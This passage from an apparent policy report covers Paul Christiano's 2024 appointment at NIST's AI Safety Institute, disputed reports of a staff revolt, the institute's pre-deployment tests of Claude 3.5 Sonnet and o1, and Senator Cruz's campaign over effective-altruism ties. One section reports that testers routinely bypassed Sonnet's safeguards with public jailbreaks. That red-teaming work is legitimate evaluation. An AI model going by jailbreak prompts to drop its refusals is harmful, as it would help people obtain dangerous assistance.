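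Christiano wrote that these numbers were meant to communicate his beliefs, "not to claim I have some kind of calibrated model", Ars Technica reported. He added that only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his job, and that he did not recommend deferring even to that one. His answers also varied from day to day. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google fired her, accused him of having "pulled random numbers" for an apocalyptic prediction. She was right that he had not used anything like NIST's methods to produce them, but Christiano had admitted this in the post.

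Christiano's forecasts were high by most people's standards but fairly ordinary among AI safety researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) compared estimates from people who took the danger seriously. Christiano's 10 to 20 percent was above the median machine learning researcher's 5 to 10 percent in one survey. It was below the average of about 30 percent among people working on alignment, and far below the more than 90 percent attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers. These people were not all answering the same question, so the ranking is approximate.

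### VentureBeat's account of a revolt

VentureBeat reported that NIST faced "an internal crisis" because staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment. It cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous. One source said that NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day.

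Two other claims had weaker support. VentureBeat wrote that the appointment "was said to come directly from" Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, but did not indicate who had said so. It also reported outrage among NIST employees, who worried that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism might damage the institute's "objectivity and integrity", but it quoted no employee on this, even anonymously. The lack of quotes matters because staff might also object to a rushed hire for reasons unrelated to the candidate's philosophy. The job was not a political appointment, and career staff could resent a cabinet secretary bypassing them to fill it, whoever she chose.

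The timing is also odd, because if staff learned of the hire only on the day the article appeared, they had just a few hours to object, threaten to resign and have word reach a reporter. Angry staff could do that, but it sounds more like a first reaction than an organized revolt. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but published before receiving a reply from any of them.

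VentureBeat also did not report how many people objected, and its wording could describe two scientists or fifty. It did not give their jobs or say whether they worked on AI or had told a manager that they might leave. It also did not say whether its sources worked at NIST. A source with "direct knowledge" could be an employee, an official elsewhere in the Commerce Department or an outsider whom an employee had called.

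Effective altruists who discussed the article online noticed the same gaps. One doubted that the text supported its headline and suspected that the sources did not work at NIST, since a reporter would normally have said so if they did. Another replied that a frightened employee might ask a reporter to leave that detail out. A third thought the story was more likely than not broadly correct but said it would be misleading if only one or two people had made threats. Another reader pointed out that the two sources might be the disgruntled staff. These readers had an interest in discrediting the report, but anyone can check their objections against what VentureBeat printed.

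VentureBeat called Bankman-Fried a "jailbird", repeated unnamed critics' view that effective altruism had become "cult-like", and dated Biden's executive order to November 2023 instead of October. These details make its report less credible and suggest that the writer was ready to believe that NIST's scientists disliked the movement, though they do not show that the sources were wrong.

Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, was the only named person to comment on the dispute, and he took both sides. He told VentureBeat that the executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. He also wrote on X that the order's deadlines were tight, so hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon".

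Kaushik nevertheless said he could "totally understand the apprehension" among NIST scientists. NIST had always done careful measurement, and an evaluation program for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was new to the agency. If the appointment drove out some of NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider. But he was responding to what VentureBeat had told him, and he later wrote that the threats would be "serious if true", which shows that he had no independent knowledge of them.

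Others soon repeated the story with more certainty. About a week later, The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "a mutiny brewing" at NIST and stated as fact that Raimondo was responsible for fast-tracking Christiano. It also said he saw the odds of AI "eradicating humanity" as a coin flip, though his published estimate that an AI takeover would kill even most of humanity was 11 percent. The piece linked him to Biden's executive order, a State Department report on AI and Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, and treated all of them as signs of one movement's growing influence in Washington.

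The evidence supports only the conclusion that some people at NIST objected and that at least one or two of them may have talked about leaving. "Internal crisis" was VentureBeat's own description. Some unhappiness is easy to believe, because NIST prizes traceable measurements and the House committee had just complained about the quality of AI safety research. Having two sources also makes the account more credible, provided that each knew something independently.

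### The April appointments

NIST announced on 16 April 2024 that Raimondo had named Christiano head of AI safety, one of five new members of the institute's leadership. Kelly had run the institute as its director since February, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, though Ars Technica described Christiano as a candidate to "helm" it.

Christiano's job was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also advise on how to run such tests and reduce any risks identified. This gave him considerable influence over the institute's technical work, but much less over its diplomacy, budget or dealings with the public.

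The other four had different backgrounds, so Raimondo did not fill the leadership with people from Open Philanthropy's circle of grantees. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed research programs for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from another part of the Commerce Department. Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, became senior adviser and was to bring in the views of civil society groups. Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had worked on the executive order at the White House and earlier on AI risk management guidance at NIST.

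Raimondo called the five "the best in their fields". Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, was "very pleased" to welcome them and said they would help establish the "measurement science" of safe AI. Critics had said the field fell short of that standard, and the head of the agency was now applying it to Christiano's work. Her statement is the closest to an official answer to the reported revolt, although agency heads rarely express doubts in a press release. Neither she nor Raimondo mentioned the threats or effective altruism. The department described Christiano's career in detail but omitted his seat at Anthropic and his center's funders.

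The announcement slightly supports VentureBeat's claim about Raimondo, since she took credit for Christiano's selection. However, she took credit for all five appointees in the same words, which is how departments usually announce appointments. The announcement does not show that she overruled anyone at NIST.

Ars Technica looked for signs of departures after the announcement and found no public statement from any NIST employee considering leaving. The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied departures because it does not comment on staffing. Nobody has publicly documented a resignation over Christiano. A few employees could have resigned quietly, but a large walkout by scientists would have been much harder to hide.

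Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had a different complaint from the one VentureBeat attributed to NIST's staff. She thought the "underlying problem" was the executive order, because its drafters had included "weird AI doomer discourse" and so directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". On her account, Christiano's appointment resulted from the order's priorities. Replacing him would have changed little, since his successor would have had the same instructions. A Senate memo later that year focused on Christiano himself.

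### Bias and expertise

People who feared that Christiano's beliefs would bias the institute had a reasonable argument even without a staff revolt. A head of AI safety decides which dangers to test for, how hard to press a model to show them, and whether a borderline result deserves a warning. Someone who thinks there is a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover will probably want to spend a small budget on that danger before others. He may also hire former colleagues who share his views and won't question that choice. NIST's name would then lend authority to conclusions that partly reflect the testers' prior beliefs.

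Christiano had expressed a preference about how to run safety tests. In an online comment about the risks of testing, he wrote that people faced "a much larger risk from underestimating model capabilities" than from causing an accident during an evaluation. This position is defensible for a safety tester. It also favors tests that draw out a model's highest possible score, which can look more alarming than what an ordinary user would see.

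Christiano's views on policy were less drastic than the word "doomer" suggests. He supported responsible scaling policies, under which developers commit in advance to stronger protections as their models become more dangerous, and to pausing if they cannot add those protections quickly enough. He thought good policies of this kind could "dramatically reduce risk" but not remove it, and that governments would still need to regulate. He also wrote that the risk was then low enough for companies to continue development if they had a good plan for detecting when it rose. He thought a pause would have significant drawbacks unless it was global and coordinated. He did not want to stop AI altogether. That goal would have made him a strange choice for an institute that needed companies to lend it their models.

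The argument for hiring Christiano was that few people had his experience. He had helped invent one of the main techniques for controlling language models, and his center had tested GPT-4 when such tests were rare. Many candidates with similar experience would have come from AI companies, which could pay far more than the institute, or from groups that Open Philanthropy funded, so a rule excluding anyone with ties to either would have left few candidates.

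Kaushik's phrase "extremely qualified" is somewhat too strong, though. Nothing in Christiano's official biography suggests training in biology, chemistry or nuclear physics. His expertise was in finding out what a model can do, and the institute needed other people to judge whether those abilities would help someone build a weapon.

Christiano could also have been too gentle with AI companies. He had worked for OpenAI and served as a trustee of Anthropic, and the institute depended on the goodwill of both. Critics who focused on doom tended to overlook this possible bias, which would have led to reassuring reports rather than frightening ones.

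### The 2024 model tests

The institute's published tests give some evidence about both kinds of bias. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It then worked with the UK AI Safety Institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. Each institute ran its own tests and shared early findings with the developer before release.

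Testers asked the models multiple-choice questions and also ran them as agents, programs that take a series of steps with software tools. In the security tests, an agent had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The American testers gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 such challenges from public competitions, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. For AI development, they gave agents a machine learning model to improve. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement, and 100 percent meant matching the best improvement by humans.

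The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and their technical reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models the testers ran for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public security challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
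| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: security, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The test results gave little cause for alarm. Sonnet did slightly worse than an older model on the American security challenges, and o1 did worse than an older model in most of the British tests. NIST described o1's performance as largely on par with existing models. The exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had.

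The American biology tests covered 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Sonnet scored well below human experts on planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, but was about level with them on tables. With access to bioinformatics software, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The models had to answer every question, so the testers tried to make the comparison fair by giving experts the score of a random guess for any question they skipped.

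In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and listed things they had not tested, including knowledge of biological weapons and whether a model helps people in a laboratory. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the same results "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety". If Christiano's fears had shaped the US institute's language, the joint report should have sounded more like the advocacy group's.

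The testers also stated how uncertain their scores were. For a test in which a model either solves a task or fails, the standard error they used for o1 comes to

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / (N − 1))

where p is the share of tasks solved and N is the number of tasks. With 18 of 40 challenges solved, o1's 45 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The best older model solved 14, with almost the same uncertainty. A different set of 40 challenges could therefore have produced a noticeably smaller gap, or a larger one. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added that the error bars did not cover another source of variation, the design of the software that turned each model into an agent.

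Sonnet's scores did vary between the two reports. It solved 32.5 percent of the American security challenges in November and 35 percent in December, a difference of one challenge. On the British apprentice-level security challenges, it solved 36 percent of 14 tasks in November and 46 percent of 13 in December. The scores for improving machine learning models are harder to reconcile. Sonnet scored 57 percent in November, but the highest December score among the comparison models, which included Sonnet, was 49 percent. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that comparison or its score fell by at least eight points, and NIST's summaries don't explain the discrepancy. The o1 report also gives two different apprentice-level scores for o1, 46 percent in one place and 36 percent in another.

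These problems are real, but they are common in new tests with few tasks and tight deadlines, and can be explained without a belief in an AI takeover. The American testers had at least chosen public sets of questions and challenges, so outsiders could repeat much of the work on a named model, which RAND's readers could not do with its biological study. But a model may have seen public questions during training and score too well, which is partly why the British testers wrote 32 of their 47 security challenges privately.

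Most of the other limits in the reports suggest that the scores were too low. The testers had little time, spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, and expected users to find better techniques after release. They disclosed that they had tuned their agents specifically for Sonnet to avoid missing a large jump in its abilities. That choice reflects Christiano's worry about underestimating models, whether or not he was behind it, but the scores were still unremarkable.

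There is little sign of favoritism toward Anthropic either. The American testers defeated Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The British testers also routinely got around the safeguards. NIST noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that developers may have further protections. The published tests of o1 did not cover safeguards, so Anthropic's report was the more embarrassing of the two. Whether federal recusal rules should have kept Christiano away from either company's model is a separate question from whether the tests were sound.

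Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the security tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. They supplied expertise that Christiano lacked in those subjects. Through this work, people with no evident connection to effective altruism also saw how the institute operated.

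The charge of bias is hardest to dismiss when it concerns the choice of subjects. The published tests covered biology, hacking, AI development and safeguards, but not discrimination, privacy or the treatment of workers. Testing whether AI can improve other AI fits especially well with the concerns of Christiano's field, where many researchers fear that such systems could speed up their own development beyond human control. NIST gave a more ordinary reason, that AI agents could make existing software more capable. But the Commerce Department had assigned Christiano to work on national security before he ran any tests, and Biden had already ordered NIST to deal with weapons risks.

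Bender's objection to those priorities is therefore more consistent with the evidence than the fear that Christiano would distort the results. She told Ars Technica that AI safety "takes people out of the picture", when the real concern should be "what people do with technology". Her criticism fits takeover scenarios well, but it fits the institute's tests less well, since most of them examined what a criminal or a terrorist might do with a model's help.

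## How Senator Cruz used the ties against the institute in 2024

Senator Ted Cruz and Emily Bender both thought the underlying problem was Biden's executive order, but only Cruz objected to nearly all of it, including its concern with bias and false information, a concern that many of effective altruism's critics on the left shared. Between July and November 2024, he wrote to the Commerce Department, RAND and the attorney general, and tried to stop a bill that would have given the institute a lasting basis in law. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, but Democrats held the majority, so he could request documents but not compel anyone to produce them.

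### The July letter about borrowed staff

On 1 July Cruz wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, about people who worked for her department while somebody else paid their salaries. The executive order had given federal agencies more than 100 tasks. In April the White House announced that the agencies had finished every task due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz asked in his letter who had done the work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He suspected that it was staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), the 1970 law that lets universities, nonprofits and others lend employees to federal agencies.

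The numbers don't prove much, because agencies already had employees who could do some of the work. Cruz recognized this, since two of his four requests concerned staff who had taken on AI duties or moved to them full time. The other two were for the number of people hired for AI work since October 2023 and for a list of everyone at the department under the IPA or a similar program, with their titles, offices, AI work and written agreements. He set a deadline of 15 July. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The release also overstated the puzzle by claiming that agencies had completed "all required actions" rather than just those due within 180 days.

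No reply from the Commerce Department appears to be public. Cruz had a fair reason to want one, because agencies did not have to report IPA loans to the government's personnel office, so Congress could not simply look them up. The department was also asking for 39 more AI-related positions, 33 of them at NIST, without disclosing how many AI staff it already had.

Cruz named two donors, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz. Politico had reported in 2022 that Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was paying for associates to work in the White House science office. Moskovitz, whom Cruz described as "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", was supposedly paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz's source for the claim about Moskovitz was a New York Post article of 8 March 2024. He did not name any fellow at Commerce or say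 which office any of them worked in. Commerce has many offices besides NIST, and at least one of them, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, was also working on AI policy. The letter therefore does not show that any externally funded fellow worked at the institute.

Cruz concluded from these two donors that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. But Schmidt no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz was a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Cruz offered no evidence that a company had directed their giving, though either man might have wanted to help companies he had a stake in.

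In a footnote, Cruz named Paul Christiano as an example of an official "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry". His evidence was that Christiano had once run a team at OpenAI, and he cited Christiano's own website for this. Cruz mentioned neither effective altruism nor the Open Philanthropy grants to Christiano's research center. He also missed Christiano's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Christiano had given up only that spring and which would have supported the argument much better than a job that ended in 2021.

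In the footnote, Cruz also wrongly called Christiano the head of the AI Safety Institute. Christiano was its head of AI safety, and Elizabeth Kelly was its director. The titles are easy to confuse, but even VentureBeat's hostile article had identified Kelly correctly in March. The error made a former OpenAI employee look responsible for the whole institute, including its budget and its dealings with OpenAI.

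### How a rumor became a fact in the Christiano memo

On 11 July the conservative news site Breitbart published a Senate Commerce Committee memo about Christiano. The memo presented as fact that NIST staff had threatened to resign over his appointment. The original story about the threat had concerned his links to effective altruism, so the memo brought into Cruz's campaign a tie that Cruz had left out of his footnote ten days earlier. The memo was not a formal request that NIST had to answer, and neither NIST nor Christiano appears to have responded publicly.

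The claim had started in March with at least two people whom VentureBeat did not name. The reporter attributed the threats to them in the first sentence, but the headline described a revolt by NIST staffers without mentioning sources. A week later, an opinion writer at The Daily Beast wrote that a mutiny was brewing.

Ars Technica was more careful in April, after Raimondo had confirmed the appointment. Its reporter referred to "rumors", called VentureBeat's report "controversial" and used the word "allegedly" when describing the threats, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Slashdot's headline contained the same mistake about Christiano's job that Cruz made in July.

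By July there was more reason for doubt than in March, when the reported threats to resign concerned an appointment that had not yet happened. Christiano had now been in the job for almost three months, long enough for angry scientists to leave, and nobody had documented a resignation. The evidence showed only that a news site had cited anonymous sources for the threats. Cruz could also have asked the department about them, but his four requests to Raimondo covered hiring, loans and reassignments, not departures or complaints.

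### Cruz's remarks on 31 July

At the end of the month the committee met to consider the bill on the institute. Cruz's prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, give his fullest account of how companies capture their regulators. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous". In his account, their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write rules for using the products responsibly. The companies then applaud the new bureaucracy because it protects them from competitors. Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture".

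Cruz ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but he attributed it to companies with something to sell and did not mention effective altruism. A senior Republican aide had made a similar case the day before, pointing to officials who used to work in the tech industry, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

Leaving out effective altruists made the story simpler but less accurate. Open Philanthropy's policy network began when there was little AI regulation for a company to capture. Many people in it believed in the danger before they or anyone they knew could profit from that belief, so a sales motive does not explain where the belief came from. It may still have been wrong, and companies may have found it useful.

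Cruz was blunter during the session. The technology news site MeriTalk quoted him as saying that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by political appointees from the White House and people from large technology companies. The description had some basis, since Christiano had worked at OpenAI and Mark Latonero at the White House, but it does not fit well with the other three people Raimondo appointed in April.

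Cruz asked his colleagues to keep AI laws "incremental and targeted", and offered as a model his own Take It Down Act, a bill against fake explicit images of real people. He also accepted that some AI risks were worth guarding against now, and gave the example of cybersecurity risks, which the institute was about to begin testing models for.

### The letters about RAND and GovAI

Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, on 13 September. He cited Open Philanthropy's gifts, Matheny's link to the Horizon Institute, and Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he described as current although Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND and former OpenAI board member, and called her an "effective altruism advocate", the letter's only mention of the movement by name. McCauley was a poor example of closeness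 to the industry, because she had left the board in the shake-up that returned Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and one of Cruz's footnotes cited a news story about former board members' warnings against letting the company govern itself.

In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz asked for a detailed account of RAND's part in the executive order and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He also asked whom RAND had hired from the government since the order, whose work at RAND other organizations had paid for, and which federal awards RAND had received for research on AI or misinformation. He gave Matheny two weeks to reply and included an email address for whistleblowers. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

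On 21 November, after Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. He focused on GovAI's links to the British government and argued that it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. GovAI had grown out of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where Christiano had been a research associate, but Cruz mentioned neither that history nor effective altruism.

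In the letter, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz pointed out that GovAI belonged to the American institute's consortium of outside organizations and that NIST had cited GovAI's work several times in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. He inferred that GovAI "seems to have helped shape" the guidance. That is plausible, but a citation shows only that the drafters used a piece of research, and most of a policy institute's work is publishing research that officials might use.

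Cruz's legal argument also had a gap. The law requires agents to register, but he called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that GovAI had to register. The argument works better for GovAI's American branch, which he described as a shell with a "virtual office", because the branch might be acting for its British parent. To show that GovAI was acting for the British government, he would have needed evidence that the government directed or paid for its political work. He cited only a joint conference in San Francisco and some research collaborations with the UK AI Safety Institute. His argument that the law's exemption for scholarship might not apply was stronger, because GovAI's own annual report described meetings with policymakers in Washington.

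Cruz's letter requested any record of GovAI's registration, its correspondence with the Justice Department about registering, and communications with GovAI or foreign counterparts under the department's own AI initiative, all by 12 December. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) presented the letter more broadly, as a call to investigate European governments. Of the recipients and targets of these letters, only GovAI has a known response. Its spokesperson said it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department and NIST did not immediately comment.

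### From funders to censorship

Each of these documents contains part of a longer argument by Cruz, and the letter to RAND comes close to containing all of it. He argued that effective altruist funders have stakes in the leading AI companies, and that people they support write the government's safety rules, which shut out smaller competitors. He also argued that officials who can decide which AI systems are "safe" can decide what those systems are allowed to tell people, which makes safety testing a route to censorship.

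The claim about stakes is true of Moskovitz, but Cruz weakened it by treating Open Philanthropy as a branch of Anthropic and OpenAI. A stake also gives someone a motive, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

The evidence that people from this network helped write policy is better. RAND, whose senior researchers had ties to Open Philanthropy, supplied text for the executive order. The connection to the institute is weaker. Christiano designed tests, which can influence policy but are not rules, and the guidance that cited GovAI was a draft for public comment that companies could ignore.

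Cruz's argument is weakest on competition. In the letter to RAND, he wrote that the order let bureaucrats monitor every company "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". In the next sentence he narrowed this to "dual-use foundation" models, the order's term for the most powerful ones, which few small companies could afford to build. The institute could not require even those developers to do anything. Voluntary standards can become burdensome if customers or insurers insist on them, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. Yet Axios reported in July that both small and large companies supported the institute. Cruz's objection would have been much stronger against a licensing system like the one RAND's Jeff Alstott had circulated in 2023.

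The support of large companies fits Cruz's claim that they applaud a bureaucracy they have captured. But companies that want to sell AI to nervous customers also have reason to like free, voluntary government tests. This more ordinary explanation fits equally well, so their support doesn't show whether the institute was captured or provided a useful public service.

Cruz had some grounds for his fear of censorship. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI listed misinformation and hate speech among the harms that developers should try to reduce. Two RAND researchers had suggested that Congress consider requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", and the Department of Homeland Security had paid RAND to study misinformation. Someone who believed the Biden administration had already pressed social media companies to suppress lawful speech would naturally worry about official standards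 for what a chatbot should refuse to say.

But these facts have little to do with effective altruism. Homeland Security, not Open Philanthropy, paid for the two misinformation contracts Cruz cited. The movement's critics on the left had complained that its money drew attention to extinction and away from misinformation and bias. Cruz treated these rival causes as one program. In the November letter he defined the "safety" that researchers worried about as "disinformation", "bias and underrepresentation" and harm to the environment. Most people who worked on AI takeover would not have expected that definition.

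The institute's published work doesn't support the charge either. None of its 2024 model tests dealt with politics or misinformation. The closest was the attempt to bypass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, since testing safeguards requires judging what a model should refuse. A future institute could have extended that judgment to political opinions.

### The bill to put the institute into law

Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 18 April 2024, two days after NIST announced Christiano's appointment. Her first cosponsors were the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper. A president had created the institute, so a later president could abolish it. In July the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, so the institute's supporters wanted a law authorizing it before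 the election.

In the version of the bill that Congress printed in December, the institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute would use public information or whatever companies chose to share, and NIST's director would gain no new enforcement power, so the bill was not a plan to regulate AI. According to *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, she wanted to use national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, in her home state of Tennessee, to test new materials, detect fentanyl and improve border security. Her case for the bill had nothing to do with human extinction.

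Two days before the committee met, more than 45 technology companies, trade groups and AI safety organizations urged Congress to pass it. They included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported.

Cruz filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the bill's text with a ten-year moratorium on the regulations in Biden's executive order, his *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and similar documents. No other senator cosponsored or supported it. Cruz also tried to strike the provision establishing the institute and to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit authority from Congress, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Those attempts also failed.

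Two other amendments succeeded. One would have required a White House directive against agency policies that promote certain ideas about race and sex or encourage developers to design AI "in an equitable way". The directive would also have covered policies under which an agency checks training data against its own view of "bias or misinformation". Cruz still opposed the committee's bill, even though that amendment made it directly prohibit something close to the censorship he feared.

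The other amendment arose directly from the dispute over borrowed staff. It covered "temporary fellows", which included any fellow, contractor or consultant who worked for an agency but was not a federal employee. Before a fellow started AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions, meaning decisions that only officials should make. Each agency's inspector general would report every year on how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them. This was the most concrete legislative result of the complaints about Open Philanthropy's money in 2024. It would have exposed outside funding without banning it or singling out any donor.

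Young added a provision for a foundation that could accept private gifts to support NIST's work. It would have to disclose its donors and keep its officers out of decisions that affected their own finances. Even so, the committee had agreed to audit private money behind agency fellows while opening a new channel for private money to NIST. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, warned that donors to the foundation might gain undue influence over the AI Safety Institute and that the new rules on fellows could put off qualified experts.

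The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). Because a voice vote doesn't record each member's position, it is impossible to count how many Republicans agreed with Cruz. The same day, the committee passed another AI bill, to give researchers more computing resources, by a recorded vote of 19 to 7.

In September the House Science Committee approved its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in the session covered by Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Republicans controlled the House, and the bill's name for the new body left out the word "safety". The main differences, as the Future of Life Institute set them out, were these:

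| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Voluntary practices for assessing AI | Measurement science and voluntary standards for AI reliability, security and safety |
| Special hiring authority | 30 people, until 2035 | 15 people, until 2029 |
| Funding | No amount given | $10 million for 2025 |
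| Expiry | Test program ends after seven years | Ends after six years |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |
| Information from companies | Confidential | Governments may not use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

The House bill was smaller and gave companies more protection, but it was not hostile to safety research. Its title dropped the word "safety", but the word still appeared throughout the institute's mission, which the Future of Life Institute considered more focused on safety than the Senate's version. House Republicans evidently objected more to the word than to safety work itself. They could have objected because they associated the word with effective altruism, with Biden or with regulation in general, but the reason isn't clear from the bill's text. The Trump administration also dropped the word when it renamed the institute nine months later.

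Neither bill became law. The law firm Mintz had warned in August, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), that an election year left the Senate "minimal time" to act. Supporters therefore hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense policy act, which Congress almost always passes. A few Senate Republicans objected, including Cruz, the committee's incoming chairman, and the defense act went ahead without it, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Cantwell reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, too late for a vote. She later said at a hearing that it and several others "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

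Cruz said he opposed these bills because they extended the regulatory approach of Biden and the Democrats, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). His replacement amendment is good evidence that he meant it. In it, he attacked Biden's order and policies on race and sex, and its main provisions did nothing about donors. Effective altruism was a useful example of outside influence for him, but he could also point to Schmidt, former employees of OpenAI and Google, and the British government. He would probably have opposed the bill even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant.

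The ties also did not drive away the bill's Republican supporters. Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker were still cosponsors in December, months after the memo on Christiano. Mike Rounds, who was not on Blackburn's list in August, had joined them by then, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The motives of the other Republicans who held out are harder to judge because Axios did not name them. The connection to effective altruism may have mattered more to them than to Cruz.

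Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill in February 2026, this time to authorize CAISI. The bill still has a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows, but its list of sections no longer includes Cruz's directive on race, sex and equitable design.

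## What federal rules say about such ties

The Senate committee's proposals on temporary fellows would have added to ethics rules that already applied to federal employees and to people on loan to agencies. Those rules deal mainly with money and jobs. Officials may not work on a matter in which they have a financial stake, and usually must stay out of one that involves a recent employer. Under these rules, it is not a conflict of interest to agree with a donor or to have worked for a group the donor funded.

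### Financial stakes and recent employers

The main criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to federal employees who take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects certain financial interests. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, these include the interests of the employee and of a spouse, minor child or business partner. They also include those of any organization where the employee is currently an officer, director, trustee or staff member, and of anyone with whom the employee is negotiating for a job. Giving advice counts as taking part. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

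The statute applies only if the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on the official's financial interest, according to *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), a summary from the Office of Government Ethics. The matter must also concern specific people or companies, or an identifiable class of them. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing by Assignment*, a legal study from Stanford, that the statute doesn't cover broad policy affecting a large and diverse group. An official who owned shares in Anthropic could not help decide whether to give the company a contract, but could probably work on a national plan for AI education.

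Employees with such an interest can recuse themselves from the matter, sell the asset, or ask for a waiver. To grant a waiver, the official who appointed them must decide in writing, before they work on the matter and after they fully disclose the interest, that it is too small to be likely to affect their work. Anyone can request a copy of the waiver.

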